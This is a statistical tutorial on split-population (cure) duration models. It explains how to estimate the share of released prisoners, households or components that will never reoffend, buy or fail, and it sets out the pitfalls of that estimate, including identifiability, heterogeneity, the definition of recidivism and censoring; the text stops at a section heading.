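# Split-population duration models: estimating the share that will never reoffend, buy or fail

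## What a split-population model assumes

A split-population duration model describes how long an event takes to happen to members of a group when some of them will never have it. It uses an incomplete record to estimate the share of the group that will ever have the event and the distribution of waiting times among those who will. Criminologists fit these models to released prisoners, only some of whom return to prison. Marketing researchers fit them to households that may never try a new product, and reliability engineers fit them to electronic components, a few of which carry a hidden defect. Medical statisticians call them cure models and have used them since the 1940s, as Mudunkotuwa, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) recount in *A Tutorial for Evaluating Cure Model Appropriateness*.

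An ordinary duration model assumes that every unit eventually has the event. For each time t, it gives the probability that the event has happened by then, and this probability approaches one as t increases. Applied to released prisoners, the model therefore implies that all of them eventually return to prison. Schmidt and Witte (1987), in *Predicting Criminal Recidivism Using "Split Population" Survival Time Models*, thought that implication unreasonable and made the probability of an eventual return a separate parameter, which is estimated and can be less than one. Most of the difficulties with split-population models come from this parameter, because it concerns what happens after the data end.

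### One cohort and its record

Suppose a prison system releases 1,000 people on one day. Five years later, a researcher searches its records and finds that 400 of them have returned to prison, along with the date of each return. The other 600 have not returned. The event is a return to prison, and the follow-up, written T, is five years. The 600 are censored units because observation ended before they had the event. The researcher knows only that their time to return, if they ever return, is longer than five years.

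Real records are much like this one but less tidy. Schmidt and Witte started from 9,457 people who left North Carolina prisons between July 1977 and June 1978, and searched the state's correction records in April 1984. Because people had left in different months, the follow-up ran from 70 to 81 months, while most studies in the field stopped at three years or less. The file recorded whether each person had returned, the length of the follow-up and, for those who had returned, how many months it took. For everyone else, the time to return was undefined.

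Some of the 600 people in the invented cohort will return to prison in year six or year twelve and others never will, but nothing in the file distinguishes the two groups. *Splitting the Sample at the Largest Uncensored Observation* (2021) assigns an infinite duration to a unit that will never have the event, so that unit is still censored at the end of any study, however long. The model gives each unit a hidden yes-or-no variable for whether it will eventually have the event. In this cohort, the variable's value is known only for people who have returned to prison.

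### The eventual share and the timing distribution

The model has two parts. The eventual share, p, is the share of units that will ever have the event, and 1 − p is the never share. The timing distribution, G(t), is the probability that a unit which will eventually have the event has had it by time t. G(t) does climb to one, because it describes only the units that will have the event. For the whole group, the probability of an event by time t is

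F(t) = p · G(t),

which rises and then levels off at p. The share still event-free at time t is what remains:

S(t) = 1 − F(t) = (1 − p) + p · (1 − G(t)).

If half the cohort will eventually return (p = 0.5) and 80% of those returns come within five years (G(5) = 0.8), then 0.5 × 0.8 = 40% of the cohort, the 400 people in the example, will have returned to prison within five years.

Splitting the population changes what a recidivism rate means. Evaluators of prison programmes had usually defined it as the percentage of people who failed within a fixed time. Harris, Kaylan and Maltz (1981), in *Recent Advances in the Statistics of Recidivism Measurement*, replaced that percentage with two measures, the fraction who will ultimately fail and the rate at which they fail over time. Two programmes with the same five-year percentage can differ on both measures, since one may have fewer people who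 will ever return while the other may only delay people's return.

The hazard is the rate at which the event occurs at a given time among units that have not yet had it. Vaupel and Yashin (1985) define it in *Heterogeneity's Ruses* as the speed at which the event-free share is shrinking, divided by that share. A hazard of 0.02 a month means about two of every 100 people still free return in the next month. The simplest timing distribution gives every susceptible unit (every unit that will eventually have the event) a constant hazard λ, so G(t) = 1 − e^(−λt).

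### Building the likelihood

A researcher estimates p and G together by choosing the pair that maximizes the likelihood, which is the probability of the observed record under a given pair. Each unit contributes one of two kinds of factor to the likelihood.

A unit with an event at time t must be susceptible, which has probability p, and must then have its event at t, which has density g(t), the slope of G at that time. Its factor is

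p · g(t).

A censored unit has reached time T without an event. Either it will never have one, with probability 1 − p, or it is susceptible and its time is still to come, with probability p(1 − G(T)). Its factor is the sum:

1 − p + p(1 − G(T)).

The likelihood is the product of these factors over all units. This assumes that one unit's outcome does not affect another's, and that the reason observation stopped is unrelated to how soon the event would have occurred. The second assumption is easy to accept when everyone's follow-up ends on the date a researcher searched the files, but less so when people drop out of the record for reasons of their own.

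Most of the difficulty comes from the censored factor, which adds the probability of never returning to the probability of not having returned yet. Only the sum enters the calculation. In the invented cohort, p could be 0.5 and G(5) 0.8, or p could be 0.8 and G(5) 0.5, which would mean that more people will return but more slowly. The probability of still being free after five years is 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6 in the first case and 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6 in the second. The 600 censored people alone therefore give no basis for choosing between a never share of 50% and one of 20%.

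Only the dates of the 400 returns can distinguish the two accounts. With a constant hazard for susceptible people, the first account requires λ = 0.32 a year and the second λ = 0.14. Both predict 400 returns after five years, but halfway through, the first predicts 276 and the second 234. A return after one year is therefore about 1.2 times as probable under the first account as under the second, while a return after four and a half years is about 1.6 times as probable under the second. The likelihood favours a large never share if returns have thinned out by the end of the record, and a small one if they are still frequent.

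A short record contains hardly any such bend. Suppose a third account in which everyone returns eventually and the constant hazard is half that of the first, 0.16 a year. After three months, the first and third accounts both predict 39 returns per 1,000 people. After one year the first predicts 138 and the third 149, and after five years they predict 400 and 553. The early months determine only the product pλ, the rate at which returns come from the whole cohort, so a large group of slow returners is indistinguishable from a small group of quick ones. Mudunkotuwa and colleagues state the general condition strictly: the follow-up must extend past the time by which all susceptible units would have had the event. Otherwise a unit censored late could be of either kind, and the data do not determine the never share uniquely. The calculation above avoided this problem by assuming a constant hazard,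 which fixed the shape of the curve beyond year five. A different assumption would have given a different never share.

### Why the group's hazard falls

The composition of the group changes as time passes, even though no individual changes. Susceptible people return and leave the pool of those still free, while people who will never return stay in it. The hazard of the whole group at time t is

h(t) = p · g(t) / (1 − p · G(t)),

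which is the hazard of a susceptible unit multiplied by the share of susceptible units among those still event-free. When the first factor is a constant λ, the group's hazard starts at pλ and sinks towards zero as the second factor does.

In the invented cohort with p = 0.5 and λ = 0.32, a susceptible person who is free at the start of any year has a 27.5% chance of returning during it. For everyone in the cohort who is still free, the average chance is lower and falls each year.

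| Year | Free at start of year | Share of these who return during the year | Share of those free at year's end who will never return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 13.8% | 58% |
| 2 | 862 | 11.6% | 66% |
| 3 | 763 | 9.5% | 72% |
| 4 | 690 | 7.6% | 78% |
| 5 | 638 | 6.0% | 83% |

The decline in the third column is an artefact of mixing people with different risks. An official who saw only that column might conclude that people settle down the longer they stay out, or that supervision works better in the fourth year than in the first, though neither is true of anyone in this cohort. Vaupel and Yashin used released convicts as their first example of this kind of error and called the observed decline a ruse.

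The same mixing can make the hazard of the whole population fall while that of the susceptible group rises. In another of Vaupel and Yashin's examples, the susceptible group's hazard climbs steadily with time and only 5% of the population is immune. Their formula gives a population hazard that peaks at about 0.064 near time 44 and falls to about 0.01 by time 75, when the hazard of the remaining susceptible members is 0.15. Schmidt and Witte found a rise followed by a steep fall in the North Carolina data and took it as a reason to fit split models, because these readily produce rapidly falling hazards.

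A falling hazard is a reason to try the model, but rather weak evidence that the model is true. Vaupel and Yashin's convicts were a mixture of two groups, 80% with a constant hazard of 0.06 and 20% with a constant hazard of 0.01. Nobody in that population is immune, yet its hazard falls from 0.05 at the start to about 0.014 by time 75, and continues toward 0.01. A split population's hazard would fall toward zero, but the two declines can look much alike until late in the record. A falling hazard can therefore reflect either a never share or unobserved differences in risk between units, which statisticians call heterogeneity.

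### How likely a survivor is to be a never

People who use these models often want to know about the units that are still event-free. What is the chance that a person who has stayed out of prison for five years will never go back? Bayes' rule gives the answer. A share 1 − p of the original group is event-free at T because it will never have the event, and a share 1 − pG(T) is event-free at T for either reason. Dividing the first by the second,

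P(never | event-free at T) = (1 − p) / (1 − p · G(T)).

*Cure-Fraction Random Survival Forests* (Ramos, Osses and Sinha, 2026) gives the same expression but lets both parts vary with the individual's characteristics. At release G is zero, so the probability equals the never share, 1 − p. It rises as follow-up lengthens and approaches one when nearly all susceptible units have had their events. With p = 0.5 and G(T) = 0.8, the probability is 0.5/0.6, or 83%, which is the last entry in the table.

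The 83% depends heavily on the estimates of p and G(5). Under the second account of the same cohort, with p = 0.8 and G(5) = 0.5, the probability is 0.2/0.6, or 33%. Both accounts fit the same observation, that 600 of the 1,000 people are still free.

The gap between "event-free" and "never" can be large in real data. In *Examining the Prevalence of Criminal Desistance*, Brame, Bushway and Paternoster (2003) studied Philadelphia men born in 1958 who had offended before the age of 18, and asked how many had stopped by 27. A simple count of those with no offence during the follow-up gave 61.2%, while a split-population model put the never share at between 36.6% and 38.3%. If both figures are right, only 60 to 63% of the men with a clean record up to 27 had finished with crime, and the rest had not yet reoffended. A third method, which counted a man as having stopped once his rate of offending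 became very low, gave 47.2%. The spread of these results supports their conclusion that the choice of model matters a great deal here.

The formula also does not identify which individuals will return. Without further information about the 600 people, it assigns the same 83% to each of them, although each will either return or not. Mudunkotuwa and colleagues therefore advise reading the model as a description of proportions in a population, not as a tool for classifying its members.

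### Origins, names and the meaning of "never"

Several fields arrived at the idea separately. In marketing, Fourt and Woodlock proposed in 1960 to predict the success of new grocery products from consumer panels' purchase records, using a model that capped the share of households that would ever buy. Schmidt and Witte trace the statistical treatment to Anscombe in 1961. Maltz and McCleary (1977), in *The Mathematics of Behavioral Change*, brought the model into criminology with data on parolees, assuming a constant hazard for those who would fail. Meeker (1987), in *Limited Failure Population Life Tests*, applied it to integrated circuits. Economists still speak of split population models and reliability engineers of limited-failure populations, according to *Continuously updated estimation of conditional hazard functions* (2025), and each field has its own word for p.

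| Field | Unit | Event | Name for p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminology | Released prisoner | Return to prison | Eventual recidivism rate |
| Marketing | Household | First purchase | Penetration limit |
| Reliability engineering | Component | Failure | Defective proportion |

The fields also differ in how good their reasons are for believing that some share will never fail, buy or reoffend. Meeker had a physical reason, because a small proportion of components leave the factory with a defect that a simple inspection cannot find and that will eventually make them fail, while the rest have virtually no chance of failing under controlled conditions. Nobody has an equivalent mechanism for released prisoners, whose circumstances and intentions can change long after release. Harris and colleagues doubted that the failure rate was exactly zero in the group assumed never to fail, so they assigned that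 group a very small rate, which turns the split model into a mixture of a high-risk and a low-risk group.

A short record hardly shows the difference between people who will never return and people who return at a very low rate. If those assumed never to return in fact had a constant hazard of 0.01 a year, about 5% of them would return within five years, and a model that treated them as immune would fit fairly well, but over forty years about a third of them would return.

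## Defining the event, the population and the ways of leaving it

A researcher who wants to estimate the share of released prisoners who will never reoffend must decide, before fitting a model, what counts as reoffending, whom to count, and how to treat people who die or move away. Each of these decisions changes the estimate.

### Rearrest, reconviction and return to prison

American statistics allow a comparison of several events within nearly the same cohort. The Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Recidivism of Prisoners Released in 30 States in 2005* (2014) follows a sample representing 404,638 people through five years of nationwide criminal records.

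| Event | Within 1 year | Within 5 years | No event after 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrest | 43.4% | 76.6% | 23.4% |
| Arrest that led to a court case | 26.3% | 60.0% | 40.0% |
| Arrest that led to a conviction | 23.0% | 55.4% | 44.6% |
| Arrest that led to a jail or prison sentence | 17.5% | 44.9% | 55.1% |
| Arrest that led to a prison sentence | 10.0% | 28.2% | 71.8% |
| Return to prison for a new sentence or a technical violation | 30.4% | 55.1% | 44.9% |

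The arrest figures come from 30 states, the return-to-prison figures from 23 and the rest from 29. The last column gives an upper limit on the share who will never have each event, because it excludes only those who have already had it. In this cohort, at most 23.4% will never be arrested again, while as many as 71.8% may never receive another prison sentence. A newspaper could report either figure as the share who "never reoffend".

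Return to prison is a broader event than a new prison sentence. It includes people who went back without a new conviction because they had broken a condition of release, for example by failing a drug test or missing a parole appointment. If the 23 states resemble the 29, roughly half of those who returned to prison within five years did so only for such a violation.

A person can commit a technical violation only while under supervision, so this part of the hazard stops when supervision ends. That may be why the rate of return to prison falls so fast. Among people who had not yet gone back, 18.5% did so in the second year and 4.7% in the fifth. For new prison sentences, the figures are 7.7% and 3.6%. A split-population model of returns would therefore be fitted to a curve that clearly flattens, but some of the flattening may come from parole terms expiring rather than from people giving up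 crime.

The choice of event also affects the timing distribution. The Bureau dates a conviction by the arrest that led to it, whereas Schmidt and Witte measured the time until a person re-entered prison, which includes the months spent on charging and trial. They noted that this delay alone might have produced the early rise in their hazard, but they could not tell from their data whether it did. The Bureau requested its criminal records in June 2011, so it would count a person arrested in late 2010 whose case was still open as not convicted. Such delays make the never share look slightly too large.

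Federal offenders show a similar spread. Crime in America's *Percent of Released Prisoners Returning to Incarceration* cites figures the US Sentencing Commission published in 2016 for 25,431 people followed for eight years. Of these, 49.3% were rearrested, 31.7% were reconvicted and 24.6% were reincarcerated. The group included people who went straight to probation, 35.1% of whom were rearrested, compared with 52.5% of those released from prison. A study that combines the two groups will report a larger share who never reoffend than a study of released prisoners alone.

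Some differences in definition matter very little. In *2018 Update on Prisoner Recidivism*, Alper, Durose and Markman (2018) found that leaving out arrests for probation and parole violations lowered the nine-year rearrest rate for the 2005 cohort only from 83.4% to 82.4%, because almost everyone with such an arrest also had one for something else.

### Offences that leave no record

All of these events are actions by police, courts or prisons. The National Academies' *The Limits of Recidivism* (2022) cautions that most administrative measures of recidivism show how the justice system responded and may not reflect repeat offending. The National Institute of Justice's acting director, introducing the institute's *Desistance From Crime* (2021), likewise calls contact with the system only a proxy for whether someone has stopped offending.

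Undetected offences distort the estimates differently depending on how often people offend. Suppose each offence has a 10% chance of leading to an arrest, independently of the others. Someone who commits one more offence and then stops has a 90% chance of looking like a person who never reoffended, while someone who commits twenty has only a 12% chance of avoiding arrest for all of them. Poor detection therefore mostly delays the recorded event for frequent offenders, which shifts the timing distribution. For occasional offenders, it removes the event altogether and inflates the estimated share who never reoffend, which longer follow-up cannot correct.

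Arrest records also contain the opposite error, because police sometimes arrest people who have done nothing. Requiring a conviction removes many of these false events but misses more real offences. An arrest-based model estimates the share of people who will never have another recorded arrest. It is safer to describe the result that way, because neither arrests nor convictions give the share who will never commit another crime.

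### Counting releases or counting people

Most recidivism studies include everyone who leaves prison in a certain period. This overrepresents people who go to prison repeatedly, because each release is another chance to enter the study.

In *American prisons are not a revolving door*, Rhodes (2014) compares the problem to a survey of shoppers in a mall. Interviewers who stop people at random on a given day will meet frequent visitors more often than occasional ones. To describe everyone who ever uses the mall, they must give frequent visitors less weight.

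Suppose that over ten years, 70 people out of a group of 100 go to prison once and the other 30 go five times.

| Group | People | Releases | Releases with no later return |
|---|---|---|---|
| In prison once | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| In prison five times | 30 | 150 | 30 |
| Total | 100 | 220 | 100 |

70% of people never return after their first release, but only 100 of the 220 releases (45%) have no later return. Both percentages come from the same histories, and no one is censored.

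Removing duplicate names does not solve the problem. The Bureau of Justice Statistics removed them by keeping only each person's first release in 2005. Suppose the releases in the example are spread evenly across the ten years, with each repeat prisoner leaving once every two years. A single year's list then has 22 different names, of whom 7 go to prison once and 15 go five times. On average, 12 of the 15 will return to prison, which is 55% of the list, although only 30% of the full population ever returns. The Bureau's figures fit this account. Among people with four or fewer earlier arrests, 60.8% had a new arrest within five years, compared with 86.5% of those with ten or more.

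Rhodes, Gaes and colleagues (2014), in *Following Incarceration, Most Released Offenders Never Return to Prison*, applied the correction to state admission and release records from the National Corrections Reporting Program. They had 13 years of data from 17 states and shorter series from others. In the unweighted data for 2000 to 2012, Rhodes reports, about half of released prisoners appear to return. After weighting the data to represent individuals, he finds that 68% do not return within twelve years, 20% return once and 11% return more than once. He thinks the curve is flat enough by the end that the lifetime share who never return is close to two in three.

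The principle is sound, but the size of the correction is harder to accept. Counting by release does not always lower the never share. If the thirty repeat prisoners in the example had gone to prison only twice each, 77% of the 130 releases would have had no later return, compared with 70% when counting people. The result depends on how often the repeaters come back. If each of the 11% in Rhodes's data who returned more than once had three releases, there would be 141 releases for 99 people, and about 70% of releases would be final. To bring that down to half, the 11% would need an average of about eight releases each in twelve years. A few states may come near this, particularly California, where return rates are very high, but it seems implausible as an average across seventeen states. Releases late in the period had less time to be followed by a return, which complicates the comparison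 but does not obviously close the gap. Some of the difference between 50% and 68% probably comes from the way the weights work, so the exact figure is less certain than the argument for weighting.

The 220 releases in the example are a complete record, yet they give a different answer from the 100 people. This answers a reader who also objected, in a comment below Rhodes's article, that the comparison with a mall survey fails because official statistics already cover nearly everyone released. With more reason, the reader worried that policymakers would take the lower return rate as a sign that prisons already succeed and that programmes for released prisoners need no money. Weighting changes the description of the population, but it does not reduce the number of people who return to prison.

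The right unit depends on the question. A prison department planning for next year's admissions needs the rate per release, because many of the people it releases have been in prison before. That rate is closer to the 61% who returned within ten years in the Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Recidivism of Prisoners Released in 24 States in 2008*. The rate per person measures how many of those who ever go to prison go back. The foreword to the National Institute of Justice volume cites the two-thirds figure to correct the impression that most people leaving prison fail, without mentioning that the unit has changed. It also presents twelve years without a return as never returning.

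This difference remains in a split-population model. When fitted to a release cohort, the model estimates an eventual share of releases, however long the follow-up. If the same person appears in the file more than once, the records also lack the independence that the likelihood requires.

### Deaths, moves and false events

Someone who dies two years after release without returning to prison will never have a return on file. Someone who moves to another state and goes to prison there will also have no return in the first state's files. Unless the researcher learns of the death or the move, both enter the model as having stayed free until the end of follow-up, which raises the estimated share who will never return.

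Schmidt and Witte acknowledged both problems in a footnote but wrote that, given their data, "there is nothing we can do about this". Their file covered only returns to prison in North Carolina, and they could not identify people who had died. They cited earlier evidence that relatively few people would return to prison in another state, but that released prisoners had a considerably higher death rate than the general population.

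When the date of death is known, a researcher can censor the person on that date, replacing the full follow-up T in the likelihood with the time of death. p then means the share who would eventually return if nobody died first. A prison department may prefer the share who will actually return, in which case someone who dies before returning counts as never returning. Censoring at death also relies on the usual assumption that censoring is unrelated to the timing of the event, which is doubtful if, say, drug use makes both death and a return to prison more likely.

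The Bureau of Justice Statistics removed the dead from its sample altogether, including anyone arrested before dying, but it could not identify every death. Alper and colleagues report that 2,173 of the 70,878 sampled prisoners had died within nine years, according to the available records. However, by 2010 their main source of death notices, the public version of the Social Security death file, held only 45% of the deaths counted by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. They estimate that adjusting for the missing deaths would raise the cumulative rearrest rate by about one percentage point, so the error seems small in this cohort.

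Moves between states probably matter more. The Bureau of Justice Statistics found that 10.9% of the 2005 cohort had at least one arrest outside the releasing state within five years. A study using only that state's records would miss fewer people than that, because some were also arrested in the releasing state. Alper and colleagues found that 7.5% of those arrested in the first year after release had an arrest in another state, compared with 14.2% of those arrested in the ninth year. Single-state records therefore miss a larger share of late arrests than of early ones. This makes arrests appear to become rarer towards the end of the record, which inflates the estimated share who will never reoffend.

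False events have the opposite effect. *A Bayesian Split Population Survival Model for Duration Data* (Bagozzi, Joo and colleagues, 2019) addresses this problem in political science, where data sets often record a case as having ended when it was still continuing. These errors make some durations too short and bias the estimated effects of explanatory variables, especially when the errors are related to those variables.

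The effect of both errors on the never share follows from simple accounting. Let m be the share of eventual returners whose return never enters the file, and f the share of never-returners to whom the file wrongly assigns a return. The eventual share in the recorded data is then

p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f.

If p is 0.5 and a tenth of real returns are missing, the recorded eventual share is 45% and the never share appears to be 55%. If no returns are missing but a tenth of the people who never return are wrongly recorded as returning, the never share appears to be 45%. The two errors can cancel, but there is no reason to expect that they will. False matches were probably rare in the Bureau's study, which linked people by fingerprint-based numbers and in which dates of birth agreed exactly in 98% of cases.

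Unrecorded exits also distort comparisons between groups. Schmidt and Witte warned that any characteristic associated with moving away or dying would show a spurious association with staying out of prison. Older people, for instance, are more likely to die during follow-up. If the file doesn't record deaths, some of the apparent effect of age on the never share will be due to mortality.

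## Fitting a constant rate and a never share by hand

Once a researcher has settled what counts as a return and whom to count, four numbers are enough to fit the simplest split-population model: the number of people released (n), the length of follow-up (T), the number who returned (k) and the average time those people took to return (m). The model is that of Maltz and McCleary, with an eventual share p and a constant hazard λ:

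F(t) = p · (1 − e^(−λt)).

The shortcut works only if everyone is followed for the same length of time. Kaplan (1979), in *Models for the Evaluation of Treatment-Release Corrections Programs*, notes that Maltz and McCleary made their estimates under this condition. When follow-up times differ, a computer has to search for the values of p and λ that maximize the likelihood.

### Separating the count from the dates

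With a constant hazard, the two factors in the likelihood become pλe^(−λtᵢ) for a return at time tᵢ and 1 − p(1 − e^(−λT)) for each of the n − k people still free. Let P stand for the share of the cohort that should have returned by the end of follow-up, so that P = p(1 − e^(−λT)). Multiplying and dividing each return's factor by 1 − e^(−λT) turns the likelihood into a product of two parts:

L = [P^k · (1 − P)^(n−k)] × ∏ [λe^(−λtᵢ) / (1 − e^(−λT))].

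The first part is the binomial probability of k returns among n people when each has probability P of returning during the follow-up. The second is the probability of the observed dates, given that all k returns fell within the follow-up. This is a truncated exponential distribution, which depends on λ but not p, so we can estimate λ from the dates alone and then use the count to estimate p.

The logarithm of the second part is k[ln λ − λm − ln(1 − e^(−λT))]. The individual dates have dropped out and only their mean remains. Setting the slope with respect to λ to zero gives the first estimating equation:

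m = 1/λ − T/(e^(λT) − 1).

The right-hand side is the average return time that a hazard of λ would produce among people who return within T. The best value of P is simply k/n, which gives the second equation:

p = k / [n(1 − e^(−λT))].

Here 1 − e^(−λT) is the fraction of eventual returns that occur during follow-up. The formula divides the observed share by that fraction.

The first equation has no algebraic solution for λ, but trial and error finds the value quickly. Suppose 30 of 100 people return within 36 months, after 15 months on average. Setting λT to 1 gives a mean of 15.05 months, which is slightly too high, and setting it to 1.02 gives 14.99. So λT is about 1.017, which makes the hazard 0.028 a month. At that rate 64% of eventual returns happen within 36 months, so p is 0.30/0.64, or 0.47. Of the 100 people, 47 will eventually return, 17 of them after the record ends, and 53 never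 will.

### When the fit leaves no never share

If λ is very small, the pool of people who will return hardly shrinks during the follow-up, so returns arrive at a nearly even pace and their mean date is just under T/2. A larger λ uses up the pool faster and makes the mean earlier, so no positive λ can produce a mean of T/2 or more. When the observed mean is that late, returns have not slowed down, and the data provide no evidence of a never share.

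A mean return time slightly below T/2 does not indicate a never share either. Even if everyone eventually returns, returns become slightly less frequent as fewer people remain free. In such a record, the second equation gives a value of p above 1. Since no share can exceed 1, the maximum likelihood estimate is p = 1, and the estimate of λ becomes the number of returns divided by the total time at risk, k/(km + (n − k)T).

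Setting p to 1 in the two estimating equations gives the exact dividing line:

m* = T · [1/(−ln(1 − k/n)) − (1 − k/n)/(k/n)].

The threshold m* is 0.49T when 10% of the cohort has returned, 0.47T at 30% and 0.42T at 60%. If the observed mean return time is m* or later, the estimated never share is zero. For 30 returns among 100 people followed for 36 months, m* is 16.9 months, slightly earlier than the 18-month midpoint of the follow-up.

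| Mean time of the 30 returns | Estimated hazard per month | Estimated eventual share | Returns still to come |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 0.060 | 0.34 | 4 |
| 15 months | 0.028 | 0.47 | 17 |
| 16.8 months | 0.011 | 0.91 | 61 |
| 17 months | 0.010 | 1 | 70 |

All four rows describe a cohort with the same 30 returns in the same 36 months. The mean would rise from 15 months to 16.8 if only six of the 30 people had returned nine months later. The counts for the first half of the record also differ only slightly. An eventual share of 0.47 implies that about 19 of the 30 returns came in the first 18 months, compared with about 16 if everyone eventually returned.

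Chance alone can move the mean by that much. Dates spread over 36 months have a standard deviation of roughly 10 months, so the mean of 30 of them has a standard error of about 1.9 months. A mean one standard error above 15 months, at 16.9, gives an eventual share of 0.98, while a mean one standard error below, at 13.1, gives 0.37. The estimated never share could therefore be 2% or 63% without the data being unusual. The uncertainty is also lopsided, because the eventual share cannot fall below the 30% who have already returned but can rise to 100%.

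Comparing likelihoods supports the same conclusion. With a mean of 15 months, the record is only 1.7 times as probable under the best split-population fit as under the best fit with no never share. With a mean of 12 months, it is 34 times as probable, which is fairly good evidence for a never share if the hazard is constant.

The method can also find a never share where none exists. Suppose everyone eventually returns, at a rate that brings back 30% within 36 months. The average return date then varies around 16.9 months across cohorts. About half of cohorts with 30 returns will have an earlier average, which makes the estimated eventual share less than 1. In about one in six, the average will be 15 months or less, and the researcher will conclude that more than half of the cohort will never return.

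Larger cohorts help because the standard error of the average return time shrinks with the square root of the number of returns. In the earlier example of 1,000 people with 400 returns in five years, never shares of 50% and 20% fitted the count equally well. They imply average return times of 1.86 and 2.21 years. That difference is about four months, and the standard error is less than one month, so the return dates would easily distinguish the two shares, again assuming a constant hazard.

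A period without returns also affects the estimate. Suppose the researcher had first examined the smaller cohort at 24 months and found all 30 returns, with a mean of 12 months. Because that mean is exactly half the follow-up, the estimated eventual share would be 1. If nobody else returned in the next 12 months, the estimate at 36 months would be 0.34. The formulas use only k, m, n and T, so the estimate would be the same whether returns had thinned out gradually or had continued steadily for two years and then stopped. The formulas therefore cannot be used to detect that a constant hazard was the wrong assumption, and other timing distributions sometimes fit much better.

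### Simulated cohorts and a one-year record

Maltz (1981), in *Developing Improved Techniques for Evaluating Correctional Programs*, used simulation to examine this instability. He generated cohorts of 100 and 1,000 people in which the true share who would eventually fail was either 1 or 0.75. Each person who was going to fail had a 5% chance of doing so each month, and the follow-up was 12 or 24 months. He then estimated the two parameters from each simulated record.

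Some of the estimates of the eventual share were exactly 1. The formulas above imply that this would happen in about 37% of cohorts of 100 people and about 15% of cohorts of 1,000 if the true share were 0.75 and follow-up lasted 12 months. A researcher with such a cohort would report that everyone will eventually fail, when a quarter of the population never will.

The usual confidence interval assumes that estimates from repeated samples follow a normal distribution. Maltz found extreme departures from normality in many practical cases, even with large samples, because p cannot exceed 1. He preferred to draw confidence regions from the likelihood function, which matched the scatter of his simulated estimates well, though he admitted that his evidence was limited. His approach seems right for short records. For the cohort of 100, a symmetrical interval around 0.47 would be misleading because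 p could plausibly be as high as 0.98 but could not be as low as 0.25.

Kaplan applied the model to an evaluation of nine pretrial intervention programmes. After one year, 18.3% of their clients had been rearrested. Kaplan estimated that 43% would eventually be rearrested, with a median time to rearrest of 462 days among that group. The evaluators had therefore stopped collecting data before half of the expected rearrests had happened. Kaplan argued that they could have noticed this during the study and continued it.

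His advice was good, but the 43% estimate is not very reliable. If every client was followed for a full year, these estimates imply that the rearrests came after 166 days on average. With 18.3% of the cohort rearrested, an average of 176 days or more would have put the estimated eventual share at 100%. That is a difference of only about ten days, which is roughly the standard error of the mean even with 100 rearrests on file.

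### The argument over the model

In 1974, Stollmack and Harris proposed that evaluators study how long people take to fail, instead of counting failures at an arbitrary date. In their data from a halfway house in Washington, D.C., the usual comparison of percentages showed no significant difference between participants and controls, but a comparison of failure rates showed one. Their model had a constant hazard and no never share. Maltz and McCleary added a never share in 1977.

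The choice of model matters most for long-range predictions. Kaplan imagined a programme with 100 clients, 25 of whom are rearrested within six months. Under the model without a never share, about 70 will have been rearrested after two years, and eventually all of them. If only half of the clients will ever be rearrested, the figures are 47 and 50. For a client who has gone 18 months without rearrest, the chance of ever being rearrested is still 100% under the first model but about 10% under the second.

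Stollmack and Harris's model is the special case p = 1, so the estimating equations partly settle the dispute for any given cohort. If the mean return time is m* or later, the two models produce the same fit. If it is earlier, comparing the likelihoods shows how strongly the data support a never share, though the support may be very weak in a small or short study.

In 1979 Stollmack objected to how Maltz and McCleary had written their likelihood, and Maltz, McCleary and Pollock continued the discussion in *Recidivism and Likelihood Functions* (1979). One question was whether the likelihood should include a constant for the number of ways to choose which k of the n people fail. The constant does not depend on p or λ, so including it does not change the estimates.

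A more substantial difficulty was measuring the precision of the estimates. Because F(t) levels off at p, the probabilities of the possible failure times add up to less than one. Statisticians call such a distribution "defective", and the standard theory for calculating variances does not apply to it directly. Stein and Lloyd (1981), in *The Maltz-McCleary Model of Recidivism*, rewrote the model without a defective distribution and so obtained variances for the estimates. Splitting the likelihood into a binomial and a truncated exponential part has the same advantage, since the probabilities in each part add up to one. In the same year, however, Maltz's simulations showed that the distribution of the estimates is lopsided near p = 1, which a variance does not capture because it measures only spread.

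Bloom, in a 1978 Harvard discussion paper, saw no reason to assume that people fall into two groups on the day they leave, one certain to fail and the other certain not to. In his model everyone starts with the same hazard, which then declines exponentially towards zero, so some people never fail. Kaplan fitted both models to a cohort with 25% rearrested after six months and 50% eventually. Their predictions never differed by more than two percentage points over the following two and a half years. Kaplan called the distinction artificial at best, since both models contain a constant ultimate probability of failure.

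For forecasting the number of rearrests, Kaplan was right. The distinction matters more to someone who wants to know what the never share means. A third account fits exactly as well as Maltz and McCleary's. Suppose everyone released has the same constant hazard a of returning to prison and the same constant hazard b of giving up crime for good, and whichever happens first is final. The share who have returned by time t is then

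F(t) = a/(a + b) · (1 − e^(−(a+b)t)),

which is the original formula with p = a/(a + b) and λ = a + b. In the cohort of 100 with a mean return time of 15 months, a would be 0.013 a month and b 0.015. No record of first returns could distinguish 100 identical people, each with a 47% chance of returning, from 47 people who were always going to return and 53 who never were. An estimated never share is therefore not evidence that a separate group existed at the time of release.

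The last early challenge concerned how well the model fitted the data. Wainer (1981), in *A Parameterization of Recidivism*, generalized the formula and tested it on the data Maltz and McCleary had used. He reported that the old model's fit was more than 16 times worse. The generalization starts from the same assumption, that the speed of failure is proportional to the number of people still to fail, but adds a constant c to the exponent:

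F(t) = p · (1 − e^(−(λt + c))).

This curve is already above zero at release (t = 0), so it allows for a burst of failures at the very beginning. Of the 257 Illinois parolees in the data, 29 failed in the first two weeks, whereas Maltz and McCleary's fit implied about 11. A constant hazard cannot produce so many early failures and also match the slower pace that followed.

The better fit barely changes the never share. Maltz and McCleary's formula gives 42% as the share of these parolees who will eventually fail. A rough version of Wainer's correction sets aside the first two weeks, fits the original formula to the 228 people still free, and then adds back the 29 early failures, which gives about 43%. The two estimates are close because failures had nearly stopped by the end of the 22-month follow-up, when 108 people, or 42% of the cohort, had failed. The shape of the curve in the first weeks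 would have mattered far more if the record had ended after six months.

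## Choosing the distribution of event times

Among the Illinois parolees, events had stopped by the end of the record. When events are still occurring at that point, the estimated never share depends much more on the formula for the timing distribution, G(t), because the formula determines how many events are still to come. In their North Carolina study, Schmidt and Witte compared five formulas by fitting each to the same people, with and without a never share.

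### Five curves for one prison record

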